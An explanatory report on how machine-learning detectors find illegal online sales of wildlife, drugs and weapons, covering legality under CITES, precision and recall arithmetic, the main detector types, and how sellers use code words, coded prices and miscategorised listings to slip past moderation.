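# Keeping AI detection of online trafficking effective as sellers adapt

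## Illicit online trade and the software that looks for it

Illicit online trade is the use of websites, social media and messaging apps to sell goods that the law bans from sale, or allows to be sold only under conditions the seller has not met. These goods include wildlife, drugs and weapons. A listing is any post, advertisement or message that offers goods for sale, whether in a web shop or in a video caption. Platforms, police forces, researchers and conservation groups search for illegal listings with software called detectors. A detector marks a listing, post or account as probably illegal trade, either by matching words against a list or by using a machine-learning model that processes text and pictures.

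According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Monitoring Online Illegal Wildlife Trade* (2024), drug and illegal arms sales take place mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only through anonymising software. Wildlife sellers mostly use ordinary shopping sites and social media, which the organisation attributes to weak regulation. Drug and weapon sellers also advertise on social media, but wildlife sellers' greater use of open sites means that researchers can find and count their listings with an ordinary search.

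### What makes a listing illegal

For most drugs, whether a sale is legal depends on the drug itself. The United Nations drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 confine controlled drugs to medical and scientific use, so a private person who offers heroin for sale breaks the law almost everywhere. For prescription medicines, it also depends on the seller, since a licensed pharmacy may sell tablets that an unlicensed seller may not. Cannabis laws vary between states and countries. The legality of a weapon sale depends more on who is involved and where they are. United States federal law lets a private owner sell a rifle to another resident of the same state without a dealer's licence, though some states have stricter rules. In Britain, the buyer of a rifle needs a police certificate.

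Wildlife is the hardest of the three, because the same kind of animal can be lawful in one sale and contraband in the next. The main international instrument is the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), in force since 1975. It has 183 member states plus the European Union, and by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's count it covers about 40,900 species. The treaty sorts them into three appendices, for which the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES Appendices* gives examples:

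- Appendix I holds species at risk of extinction, such as gorillas, sea turtles and giant pandas. A specimen needs both an import and an export permit to cross a border, and the import must not be primarily commercial.
- Appendix II holds most of the species, among them lions, American alligators and many corals. Trade could endanger them if nobody controlled it. An export permit is enough unless national law asks for more.
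- Appendix III holds species that one country protects and for which it wants other members' help, such as walruses and map turtles. Exports from that country need a permit, and exports from elsewhere need a certificate of origin.

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, reproduced by InforMEA, defines trade as export, re-export, import and the landing of specimens from international waters. A sale within one country falls outside that definition, and national law governs it. But the treaty requires its members to penalise trading or possessing specimens in breach of its terms.

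Several provisions make it impossible to tell from a photograph whether a sale is legal. Appendix II includes some species only because they resemble others that need control. An Appendix I animal bred in captivity for commercial purposes counts as an Appendix II animal. A specimen acquired before the treaty applied to it can travel with a certificate saying so. Two listings may therefore show parrots of the same species at the same price, one hatched in captivity and the other taken from a nest, without including the papers or history that would distinguish them.

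A species' rarity also doesn't show whether a listing is illegal. Mongabay's *Endangered shark trophies dominate the online wildlife trade, study finds* (2025) describes a survey of mostly legal trade in which shark trophies made up nearly two-thirds of the advertised products, and 73% of those trophies came from endangered or critically endangered species. The Oxford Martin School's *Global wildlife trade far larger than estimates suggest, new research reveals* (November 2026) reports 107,356 species in use or trade and an estimate that legal trade is worth roughly ten times as much as illegal trade, though both values are hard to establish.

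Online listings for live animals may contain little information. For *Primates for Purchase* (2026), a report by the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the International Fund for Animal Welfare and the World Wildlife Fund, a former federal wildlife agent spent six weeks in mid-2025 searching Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube for primates for sale in the United States. The agent found 1,131 posts by 122 users, offering at least 1,614 live primates. About 41% of sellers claimed to have documents or proof of legality, but none included it in their listings. About 85% of the posts gave no known location, although ownership rules vary by state.

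Platforms also have their own rules, which are often stricter than the law. All four companies in the primate study prohibit sales of live or endangered animals, so a post can break their rules even when its seller commits no offence. If a company builds a detector from its own past removals, a flag is therefore evidence that a post broke the company's rules, and only indirectly evidence of a crime.

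### How large the wildlife trade is

The most recent overview of the illegal online wildlife trade is a review by Enrico Di Minin of the University of Helsinki and colleagues, published in *Nature Reviews Biodiversity* in August 2026. *Online Marketplaces Increasingly Endanger Biodiversity, Study Finds* (McLendon, 2026) reports that sellers illegally trade thousands of species on mainstream services including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, eBay and Alibaba. Much of this activity is on openly accessible pages or in private areas of social media. Some of the species had not previously seemed at risk from illegal trade. The review gives no total because the researchers found gaps in the data that leave the full scale of the trade unknown, according to Ynet's *Illegal wildlife trade spreads across social media, threatening thousands of species*.

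Two numbers in press coverage of the review need care. The count of 33,006 specimens on 280 online marketplaces comes from IFAW's *Wanted* (2014). Investigators gathered it from 9,482 advertisements in 16 countries over six weeks in early 2014, so it is weak evidence of the current market. Malinga (2026), in *Social media fuels online wildlife trade*, credits the review with the figure of more than 1,600 primates, but that count comes from *Primates for Purchase*.

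Larger tallies exist, but they depend heavily on who searched and where. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime counted 103,491 suspicious advertisements across 33 monitoring studies published between 2017 and 2024. A single Australian study of the pet trade supplied three-quarters of them. The total also includes endangered species whose sale was poorly regulated or unregulated, so "suspicious" does not always mean illegal. Eco-Business' *Illegal wildlife trade thrives on Facebook, report says* describes more recent monitoring that found about 22,000 animals and parts for sale between April 2024 and March 2026, over three-quarters of them on Facebook. All of these counts are best read as lower bounds on suspicious activity in the places searched, not as estimates of the whole trade.

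### From listing to delivery

*Primates for Purchase* also traces a typical sale. A buyer types a search term that the platform has not blocked and finds a post hinting that an animal needs a home. The buyer asks about it in the comments, and the seller moves the conversation to WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted. They arrange payment and transport there. Malinga reports that the animal or product then travels by post, courier, luggage or cargo, often under a false declaration. Some sellers ship straight to the consumer, and these parcels bypass large-scale smuggling networks, according to Gibson's *Crackdowns alone won't stop online wildlife trafficking* (2026).

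The company that hosts the listing sees the beginning of this sequence well and the end hardly at all.

| Step | What the hosting platform can see |
|---|---|
| Public listing | Text, pictures, video and the account's history |
| Public comments | The whole exchange |
| Private chat on the same platform | The messages, unless end-to-end encryption hides them; otherwise accounts, timing and user reports |
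| Chat on another company's app | Nothing after the invitation to move |
| Payment | Only payments through the platform's own checkout |
| Delivery | Nothing, unless the platform arranges shipping; carriers and customs may inspect the parcel |

The table applies to companies that want to stop illicit sales on their platforms. Operators of dark-web drug markets usually take a commission on each sale, so police and researchers have to study the listings from outside.

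### Who runs detectors, and what follows a flag

Platforms can see the most, since they hold every listing and the account records behind it. Several belong to the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online, whose members have removed or blocked more than 11 million listings, according to IFAW. That older figure counts breaches of company policy and does not show how many listings the companies missed. There is some evidence of missed listings on YouTube, where Google staff who volunteered to search for the primate study found 154 videos offering 237 animals, the oldest from January 2020.

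Governments run searches too. The practices that CITES (2024) collected include wildlife cyber-crime units in which game wardens and police monitor platforms with non-governmental organisations. Conservation groups and universities mostly work from public pages. Some collect data by hand and others use automated tools, as the Global Initiative does in its network of AI-assisted monitoring hubs.

A flag can lead to removal, human review or an investigation. Removal is quick and a platform can automate it, but the seller can post again. In human review, a person checks the flag before a decision is made. *From Forest Extraction to Digital Markets*, an August 2026 paper on the macaw trade, argues that automated screening needs expert validation, partly because online sales make it harder to identify species and preserve evidence. Investigation is slow and expensive, so investigators reserve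 it for more serious cases. *Primates for Purchase* recommends removal for the primate products it found on company platforms, because they showed no signs of organised crime, and suggests that companies report signs of organised trade to law enforcement.

### Counting a detector's errors

A flag's usefulness depends on recall and precision. Recall is the share of illegal listings that the detector finds. Precision is the share of flagged listings that are illegal. A false positive is a lawful listing that the detector flags.

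Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 listings, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of lawful listings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flags fall on lawful sellers, even though the detector judges 99% of all listings correctly. (Software that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time, which is why overall accuracy is a poor measure here.) The trouble comes from the rarity of illegal listings. If *p* is the share of listings that are illegal, *r* the recall and *f* the share of lawful listings wrongly flagged, then

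precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also very small. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, this detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of lawful listings, an eleventh of its current rate.

The same problem arises in real searches. *Online wildlife trade in species of conservation concern*, a study of 156 Philippine animals and plants on five digital platforms, identified about 5,000 highly relevant instances of trade in 1.47 million posts, or roughly one in 300. The hypothetical detector would be more precise on such a collection, at about 23%, but about three in four of its flags would still be wrong. The researchers found manual validation essential.

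Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Automatic removal would take down the listings of 9,990 lawful sellers. Human review, at one minute per flag, would take about 180 hours, which a large company can manage but a small conservation group probably cannot. A police unit could hardly open 10,890 files to find 900 offenders.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of flagged listings, but the 100 missed listings are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones that nobody has looked at. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged listings would contain, on average, one missed listing.

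All these figures describe one set of listings at one time, and listings change. Drift is change over time in the data a detector receives, and much of it has nothing to do with the detector. Fashions in pets change, and so does the law. The CITES conference of November and December 2025 protected 77 more species, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (2025), so some sales came under new controls even though the listings stayed the same. An adversary, meaning a seller who responds to the detector, causes a different kind of change. Adversaries keep using whatever gets through and drop whatever doesn't, so new listings concentrate where the detector is weakest. AZA, IFAW and WWF saw something like this when platforms suspended users for openly commercial wording. Posts that called the sale an adoption stayed up, and suspended sellers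 soon returned with altered wording or new accounts. That they did this to avoid detection is an inference, and most sellers in that study made little effort to hide. But where sellers do respond, using a detector can lower its recall, so a drop in flags may mean either fewer illegal sales or better disguised ones.

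## What each kind of detector relies on

Sellers can lower a detector's recall by changing their listings, but how far depends on which part of the listing the detector uses. Developers have built detectors from keyword lexicons, classifiers trained on text and sale data, image models, large language models, and models of the links between accounts. Some systems combine two or three of these. Researchers have tested them on very different collections, so scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

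### Keyword lexicons

A lexicon is a list of terms that a detector or analyst searches for. The software checks a listing for these terms and returns a match or no match, so it relies only on the seller's vocabulary. Some lexicons require two matches, such as an animal's name and a body part. Lexicons stay in use because they cost little to run, an analyst can add a term in a minute, and anyone can see which term caused a flag. *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning* (Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues, 2026) reports that eBay scans advertisements for words such as "ivory".

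Searching marketplaces for animal names returns mostly irrelevant products, even when sellers hide nothing. In *A Flexible and Scalable Approach for Collecting Wildlife Advertisements on the Web*, Barbosa, Chakraborty and Freire (2024) searched online marketplaces for 1,017 names of highly protected animals and processed 954,684 of the resulting pages. They used a language model to classify the products by their names. It labelled 1,080 as real animals and 49,211 as animal body parts, together about 5% of the pages. Much of the rest was toys, postcards, decorations and similar items. The 5% is approximate because the model makes mistakes.

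A lexicon can be as short as one word. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Wildlife Product Trading in Online Social Networks*, flagged every Twitter post that contained "ivory" and measured a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 1.00. Both numbers overstate the method's performance. The precision is inflated because the researchers built their collection with ten ordinary posts for each sales post, and sales posts are far rarer on the live site. An earlier study that they cite examined 138,357 suspicious tweets and found 53 that promoted ivory, or about one in 2,600. The recall was perfect because the test portion had only about 26 sales posts and all of them happened to use the word, but the researchers found a sales post without it elsewhere in their data.

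### Classifiers trained on listing text and sale data

A classifier replaces the yes-or-no match with weights learned from labelled examples. In the simplest version, software first turns each listing into a row of numbers, one for each term:

*x* = (times the term appears in the listing) × log(*N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of listings in the training collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. A word that appears everywhere gets a value near zero, and a rare word gets a high one. The classifier then adds up the numbers,

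score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

and flags the listing if the score passes a threshold. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A support vector machine, a common classifier of this type, chooses them to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups of examples. Price, category and location can enter the sum as further values of *x*. The signal is therefore a combination. If a seller removes one telling word, the score falls, but the remaining words and the sale data may keep it above the threshold.

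In an early example of this approach, Hernandez-Castro and Roberts used data mining in 2015 to find potentially illegal elephant ivory on eBay. Tamosiunas and colleagues describe this line of work as a search for suspicious patterns in listing metadata, the structured fields that accompany an item. These fields help because a seller who avoids the word "ivory" still has to fill them in. The platform holds all of them, but outsiders often can't collect them. In their 2023 crawl, Barbosa and colleagues recovered a price from 72% of pages and a location from under 3%.

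Newer text classifiers start from a small language model such as BERT, which represents each word according to the words around it, so they can tell an ivory carving from an ivory-coloured bedspread or a greeting to followers in Ivory Coast. On the same test as the one-word filter, Mou and colleagues raised precision from 0.46 to 0.72 with BERT, at a recall of 0.94. RoBERTa, a related model, had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84. The test contained so few sales posts that each one changes recall by almost four percentage points, so the ranking of the two models could easily reverse.

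Any such classifier also depends on who chose and labelled its training examples. Platforms can use listings they have removed and reports from the public. In *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild* (2025), the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online asks people to report suspicious listings, partly because the reports help its 41 member companies train their models. Researchers without such data sometimes use a lexicon to pick training examples, but the classifier then inherits the lexicon's gaps. In *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025) selected advertisements for shark and ray products whose titles named both an animal and a body part. The resulting classifier had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.67. With a broader selection method, described below,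 recall rose to 0.90 and precision fell to 0.84.

### Image models

An image model receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers of a neural network combine neighbouring pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and a final layer turns these into a probability for each class. The output may be one label for the whole picture, a labelled box around each object, or a label for every pixel. The model relies mainly on the appearance of the goods, but it can also rely on anything else that tended to appear with them in the training pictures.

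Tamosiunas and colleagues' classifier, released in October 2026, separates carved ivory from bone. An expert working from a photograph would look for Schreger lines, a cross-hatched pattern visible in cross-sections of elephant and mammoth ivory. The researchers had 541 photographs, of which they used 410 for training and validation and 131 for testing. Their network estimates, for each pixel, the probabilities that it shows ivory, bone or background. The software then averages

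(*p*ivory − *p*bone) / (*p*ivory + *p*bone)

over all the pixels outside the background. The result lies between −1 and +1. An item above 0.3 counts as ivory and one below −0.3 as bone, and the software leaves anything in between undecided.

The best version was right on 59% of the test pictures, wrong on 14% and undecided on 27%. Its area under the curve was 0.81, which means it would score a randomly chosen ivory picture higher than a randomly chosen bone picture 81% of the time. That is well above chance, but too weak for automatic removal.

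The model classified most items with clear Schreger lines correctly, but its predictions also correlated strongly with how the photographer had lit the object. When the researchers randomly altered hue and saturation in the training pictures to make the model less sensitive to colour, it labelled most of the test items as ivory. Some of its apparent accuracy therefore depended on colour and lighting, which can vary between photographs of the same carving. Most of the pictures were also professional shots of specimens. Tamosiunas and colleagues estimate that operational use would need more than 10,000 images from real marketplaces, including badly lit and deliberately misleading ones.

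A tool from the University of Helsinki relies on a much larger collection of images. Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin (2025) first described it in a preprint, *Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning*. The journal *Conservation Biology* has since published the study, as Tierwelt's *KI-App erkennt illegale Wildtierprodukte im Netz* (2026) reported in November. Staff of the International Fund for Animal Welfare compiled 39,941 images of elephant, pangolin and tiger products and of look-alikes in wood, marble and plastic. Look-alikes made up 58% of the collection, which suits the task because marketplaces are full of them. The coverage of real products is uneven, with 6,893 pictures of ivory and 22 of elephant skin.

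The network first proposes boxes that may contain an object, then classifies the contents of each box. Overall accuracy was 84.2%. It was over 90% for pangolin and tiger products, 82.1% for look-alikes and 71.1% for elephant products, where carved ivory is hard to tell from similar materials. The team also put the model into a smartphone app and tested it on 138 further images. It classified 126 correctly, but only 15 of the 21 items that did not come from wildlife.

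For anyone scanning a marketplace, a detector's accuracy on look-alikes matters more than its overall score. Suppose that one in a hundred carvings and curios on a site is a real wildlife product, and that a detector finds 90% of those but mislabels 18% of the rest. Only about 5% of the items it flags would then be real wildlife products. A flag is far more likely to be correct when a customs officer points the app at one suspicious object, because the officer has already ruled out most ordinary items.

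Kulkarni and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's output. These regions were usually carved detail, individual scales or the curved edges of claws. In some pictures that the model labelled correctly, they were in the background, which suggests that the model had learned something about the settings in which people photograph these goods.

Neither image tool can establish that a sale is illegal. The United Kingdom has banned almost all ivory sales since June 2022 but exempts some old items, such as portrait miniatures made before 1918. Tamosiunas and colleagues' model can't distinguish old carvings from new ones. The Helsinki app marks items for review and leaves the legal decision to the authorities, according to Tierwelt.

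Images are also weak on their own because many sellers don't post any. About a third of the ivory sales posts that Mou and colleagues collected had no picture. Their image-only models had a precision of around 0.3, far below the text models. A model that combined text with pictures reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.93, slightly better overall than text alone. Much of that gain came from software that extracted text from the pictures, where some sellers put the price or web address.

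### Large language models

A large language model can label a listing using a plain-language instruction, such as to mark products made from real sharks but leave out fossils. The model computes which words are most likely to follow the instruction and listing, and those words serve as the label. An analyst can change the task by rewriting the instruction. Developers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on labelled listings) and add a final layer that outputs a class directly. Both methods rely on the meaning of the whole text, so a reworded listing with the same meaning should get the same label. However, the model may fail to capture the meaning of an unfamiliar code word.

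Whether this extra capacity helps depends on the task. In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (March 2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, on texts from dark-web sites. They had 4,178 texts in more than 20 languages, mostly English, and kept 418 for testing. The two tasks were to separate illicit from lawful content and to assign each text to one of 40 categories, such as illegal drugs or counterfeit credit cards.

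For the second task they report a macro F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall into one number,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the macro version averages it over the categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Illicit or not: accuracy | 40 categories: accuracy | 40 categories: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
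| Llama 3.2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Naive Bayes (word frequencies) | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

On the first task, a weighted sum of word counts did about as well as a model with three billion parameters, since the difference of 0.01 amounts to about four texts. Llama's advantage appeared on the rare categories, where a word-based classifier has few examples to learn from. Some of that advantage may come from training, because Tran and colleagues gave rare categories extra weight when they trained Llama, Gemma and BERT, but mention no such step for the support vector machine. However, BERT still scored only 0.34 with the same weighting.

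The study doesn't show that the simpler model would work as well on a mainstream platform. Dark-web vendors probably have less reason to disguise what they sell, and word counts are more useful when sellers use plain vocabulary. Tran and colleagues did not test any of the models against sellers who change their wording.

Cost is the other difficulty. Barbosa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that labelling about 700,000 advertisements with GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would cost $14,000, at roughly two cents a request. Their solution was to have GPT-4 label a small sample and to train a BERT classifier on those labels. A random sample would contain too few relevant advertisements, so they devised a procedure for choosing a better one:

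1. Software groups the advertisements by topic, so that shark toys and shark jaws tend to land in different clusters.
2. For each cluster it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters α + wins and β + losses, and it selects the cluster with the highest draw. Clusters with a good record come up often, while the others still get an occasional turn.
3. It takes a batch of advertisements from that cluster, favouring those that the current classifier marks as relevant, and GPT-4 labels them.
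4. It retrains the classifier and measures it against advertisements that experts have labelled. An improvement counts as a win for the cluster. Otherwise the cluster records a loss and the software restores the previous classifier.

The loop repeats until the classifier is good enough or the budget runs out. The shark and leather tasks each used 2,000 GPT-4 labels, at a cost of about $40, and the broader animal-products task used 4,000. Experts labelled around 500 advertisements per task for evaluation.

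| Task | Advertisements | Small classifier, F1 | GPT-4 directly, F1 | Cost of GPT-4 on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and ray products | 14,533 | 0.873 | 0.946 | $320 |
| Leather from endangered animals | 152,495 | 0.855 | 0.850 | $3,350 |
| Any animal product | 699,907 | 0.816 | 0.827 | $14,000 |

The cheap classifier nearly matched GPT-4 on two tasks but did clearly worse on the shark task. It depended heavily on label quality. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the three F1 scores dropped to between 0.59 and 0.69. Adding photographs raised the leather score to 0.940 but lowered the animal-products score to 0.765. Barbosa and colleagues point out that a seller's picture may not show the item on sale.

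All three tasks concern what a product is made of, which alone doesn't show whether it is illegal. A crocodile-skin belt, for example, can be legal. Experts still had to study the output to find restricted species, and on eBay they found jaws of several protected sharks still openly for sale. The models in both studies are well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores probably understate how well a current model could do on the same listings.

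A small classifier fine-tuned and distilled in this way is fixed once training ends, so if sellers change their wording, someone has to notice and pay for a new round of labels. An analyst who queries the large model directly can change the instruction the same day, but pays for every listing the model checks.

### Links between accounts

The detectors described so far judge one listing at a time. A link model works on a graph, in which the points are accounts and the lines join accounts that follow each other or share something, such as a phone number, an address or a photograph. In a graph neural network, each account begins with a list of numbers that describes its own posts. The software then replaces this list with a combination of the account's numbers and its neighbours':

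new description = *f*(average of the account's description and its neighbours' descriptions),

where *f* is a function learned in training. After two rounds, each description contains information from accounts two steps away. The output is a suspicion score for an account or a group, and the signal is who or what the account is connected to. An account with harmless wording can therefore score highly because it shares a phone number with known sellers.

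Links can also be used without a neural network, to decide where to search. Mou and colleagues began with nine tweets that earlier researchers had identified as ivory promotion. They collected the accounts that posted them, those accounts' followers and the accounts they followed, and then the next layer of connections. Collecting up to 3,200 past posts from each account gave them more than ten million posts. A text-and-image model ranked the posts, two annotators checked about 2,500 of the highest-ranked in each round, and the model learned from their labels. Of the 8,676 posts labelled, 255 were sales posts, from 85 users. That is about 3%, compared with 0.04% in the keyword-based study that had supplied the nine tweets. Part of the increase came from the ranking model, and the researchers did not measure how much came from the links alone.

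The same data show that a link by itself is weak evidence. More than 2,100 users in that neighbourhood had written posts that ranked as suspicious but turned out to be ordinary. Collectors, auction followers and campaigners against the trade all have reasons to follow people who sell ivory. The method also misses any group of sellers with no connection to the starting accounts.

Research on link models is further along for other kinds of crime. *IMBWatch* (Varadarajan, Ray and Albert, 2026) presents a graph neural network for finding illicit massage businesses, many of which are fronts for sexual exploitation and forced labour. These businesses often change staff, locations and advertisements but reuse phone numbers and addresses, and the model tracks these connections over time. It has not been shown to work for wildlife, drugs or weapons. For drug selling on Instagram, Tran and colleagues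 list MetaHG, a system that combined text and images in a graph with several types of points and lines. It reached 93.54% accuracy on 79,705 posts, but when sellers are rare, a detector can have high accuracy and still have low precision.

Platforms have a large advantage here because they hold the account records. In the 2023 crawl, Barbosa and colleagues could extract a seller's name from only 8,910 of 954,684 pages. Seller names can make enforcement more efficient when they are available. In the eBay leather data that Barbosa and colleagues gave to criminologists in 2025, the 100 busiest of 8,347 sellers had posted about a fifth of the animal-product listings. Acting against an account that posts thirty listings does more than removing one listing, provided the seller can't easily return under another name. Researchers have also tried to use writing style to link a returning seller's accounts.

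### What it costs a seller to change each signal

A seller can change any of these signals, but many of the changes affect buyers as well as the detector. eBay bans ivory, so some sellers describe it as something else. Most of their advertisements still include high-resolution photographs, according to Tamosiunas and colleagues, which let buyers recognise the ivory from its lines and the quality of the carving. Removing the photographs would deprive an image model of its signal, but it would also deprive buyers of their main evidence that the goods are real. Sellers face a similar constraint in public posts. The ivory sales posts that Mou and colleagues collected had an average of 3.3 hashtags, against 1.0 in ordinary posts, and about twice as many links, presumably because sellers wanted strangers to find the posts.

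A signal is therefore more durable when the sale depends on it. The table applies that principle to each signal. Its entries are inferences from how detectors and sales work, since none of these studies measured what sellers lose by changing a signal. That loss will differ between a one-time seller and a business with regular customers.

| Signal | Detectors that use it | Cost of changing it | What the seller would lose |
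|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name of the good | Lexicons; text classifiers | Very low | Buyers who search for that name |
| Other wording in the listing | Text classifiers | Low, but it recurs with each listing | Details that help buyers judge the goods |
| Price, category and location | Classifiers that use sale data | Low | Buyers who filter by these fields; time spent answering questions |
| Meaning of the whole listing | Large language models | Moderate, because the offer itself must become obscure | New buyers who can't tell what is for sale |
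| Visible features of the goods | Image models | Moderate | Proof that the goods are genuine |
| Lighting and background | Image models, often unintentionally | Low | Usually very little |
| Phone numbers and other contact details | Link models | Moderate | Past customers who use the old details |
| Account history and followers | Link models | High, because both take time to rebuild | Reputation, audience and repeat trade |

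## Coded words, prices and pictures

Sellers can easily replace the plain name of a good, and investigators have documented substitutes in the wildlife, gun and drug trades, but the quality of the evidence varies. Researchers have counted coded wildlife listings, and journalists have tested disguised gun listings by writing to the sellers. For drugs, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) publishes a guide that shows codes but includes no counts.

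### How coding works

A code word is a word, phrase, emoji or number that a seller uses instead of naming a good or price plainly. The main coding methods cause different problems for a lexicon.

| Method | What changes | Why a lexicon has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | Some characters, while the word stays readable | The text no longer matches the listed term |
| Sound | The word gives way to one that sounds similar | The two may share few characters or none |
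| Reassigned word | An ordinary word gains a second meaning | Adding it to the list flags everyone who uses it normally |
| Symbol | An emoji, letter or number stands for a good, price or quality | Most symbols also have innocent uses |
| Another language | The plain word appears in a language the list doesn't cover | The list lacks the translation |
| Decoy product | The listing names a lawful item related to the real one | The text describes something the seller could lawfully offer |

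Altered spelling is the easiest of these to catch, because software can accept near matches. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. "Colour" and "color" have an edit distance of 1. But near matching lowers precision, especially for short words such as "gun", which is one letter away from "gum", "fun" and "sun".

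Substitution by sound is best known from Chinese, in which many characters share a pronunciation and internet users have swapped them to get around political censorship. This use doesn't show how common the method is among traffickers.

The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, searched Facebook for the Vietnamese name for pangolins and found half a dozen public posts selling pangolin scales, according to BuzzFeed News' *Wildlife Traffickers Are Setting Up Fake Zoos On Facebook*. The sellers may have been writing for Vietnamese-speaking buyers rather than disguising their posts, but an English lexicon would still miss them.

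Sellers probably need to hide different things depending on what the page already shows. Every eBay listing is an offer, so an ivory seller there has to hide the material. On Facebook, a picture of a bird breaks the rules only when the post offers the bird for sale, so a seller there can show the bird and disguise the price.

### Ivory on eBay

eBay has banned ivory since 2009. Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, examined whether sellers in different countries use the same words to get around the ban. They started with 30 code words and phrases that IFAW had identified in 2014 and dropped those that were redundant, too generic or hard to translate. They translated the remaining 19 into French, Italian and Spanish. Between 18 January and 5 February 2017 they searched the antiques sections of eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites, looking at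 only the first 100 results when a search returned more than 5,000. They identified elephant ivory mainly from Schreger lines in the photographs. In the published results, a letter stands in for each code word so as not to compromise enforcement.

Alfino and Roberts found 183 ivory items from 113 sellers among the 15,152 advertisements their searches returned. Even a list made entirely of code words therefore had very low precision, from 1.1% of the advertisements examined on the British site to 6.4% on the Spanish one. Six of the 19 words accounted for nearly 80% of the ivory items.

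To compare countries, they ranked the words by the number of ivory items each had found and calculated a rank correlation. When no two words tie, this is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a word's ranks in two countries and *n* is the number of words. A value of 1 means the same order in both countries, and 0 means no relationship. The three pairs among France, Italy and Spain scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Pairs that included the United Kingdom scored between 0.60 and 0.70, still more than chance would readily explain.

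Alfino and Roberts translated a single English list and removed terms that translated badly, which made some agreement among the four countries likely. They could not have found a code word used only by Italian sellers, for example, so their results don't show whether sellers in the four countries share their whole vocabulary. The results do support their modest recommendation that when police in one country learn a new code word, they share it with agencies elsewhere, even across languages.

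Words that IFAW had identified by 2014 still led to ivory in 2017, so sellers kept using at least some of the code words for more than two years after investigators knew them. Sellers may also have added new words, which a search based on the old list would have missed.

Sellers who left out the word "ivory" often kept details that made the sale look lawful. Of the 183 items, 139 came with a claim about age or certification, and sellers dated 82 of them to before 1947, the cut-off for antiques under European Union rules. Three-quarters of the sellers offered only one item, which suggests the codes had spread well beyond professional dealers.

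### Prices in code on Facebook

In March 2026, the investigative group Bellingcat and the environmental news site Mongabay published a joint investigation of nine Facebook groups in and around Jakarta that traded animals, including protected species. *How Wildlife Traffickers Are Using Coded Language to Sell Protected Animals* (Postma, 2026) puts their combined membership at more than 70,000, though some people may be counted more than once. In eight of the nine groups, members wrote prices in a code. A letter stood for a banknote of a certain value, and the number beside it showed how many notes.

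One group's public description told members to use codes so that the group would stay safe from a ban. Few studies of evasion have such direct evidence of motive. An Indonesian news outlet that Postma cites also says that animal traders on Facebook commonly use price codes to get around automated moderation. A Global Initiative study of the Indonesian parrot trade, which covered 62 buy-and-sell groups on Facebook, found evidence that sellers used code words to evade automated monitoring of text.

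Much of the trade in the nine groups was still conducted openly. One group's name translates as "West Bogor Animal Selling and Trading Forum". Its members posted more than 200 advertisements in one week, 18 of them for threatened species. Three of the groups had existed for at least five years.

Bellingcat asked Meta, which owns Facebook, whether its moderation systems could handle the price codes, including codes inside pictures. Meta replied that "bad actors constantly evolve their tactics" and closed all nine groups. However, the code is simple and apparently long-standing. The reporters don't establish whether Meta's software missed the posts or flagged them and no action followed, so it is unclear which part of the system failed.

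A Jakarta-area pet shop linked to the groups disguised its listings differently on Tokopedia, Indonesia's largest online marketplace. Mongabay found that the shop had filed many of its 71 listings under books, toys and other unrelated categories. This changes the sale data but not the words or photographs, so it would mainly affect a detector that used the category as a signal or searched only the pet section. Some of the animals may have been legal to sell.

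### How common coded wildlife listings are

Xu, Cai and Mackey (2020) give the most detailed count in *The illegal wildlife digital market*. In March and April 2019, they used software to search Facebook for Chinese terms related to elephants, rhinos and hawksbill turtles, and to collect recent posts from the accounts they found. They then checked all 10,303 posts by hand and identified 639 that appeared to sell wildlife. Of the 638 with text, 301 (47%) used a code word instead of a species-related word. Another 21 used neither kind of word but had an animal emoji, and five had only a vague invitation to look.

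Coding varied by species, appearing in 64% of the elephant posts and 27% of the tiger posts, but in none of the posts for bears, whales or walruses. The search terms may explain part of this variation, since 36 of the 43 concerned ivory, and a search that covers more of a product's vocabulary finds more of its codes.

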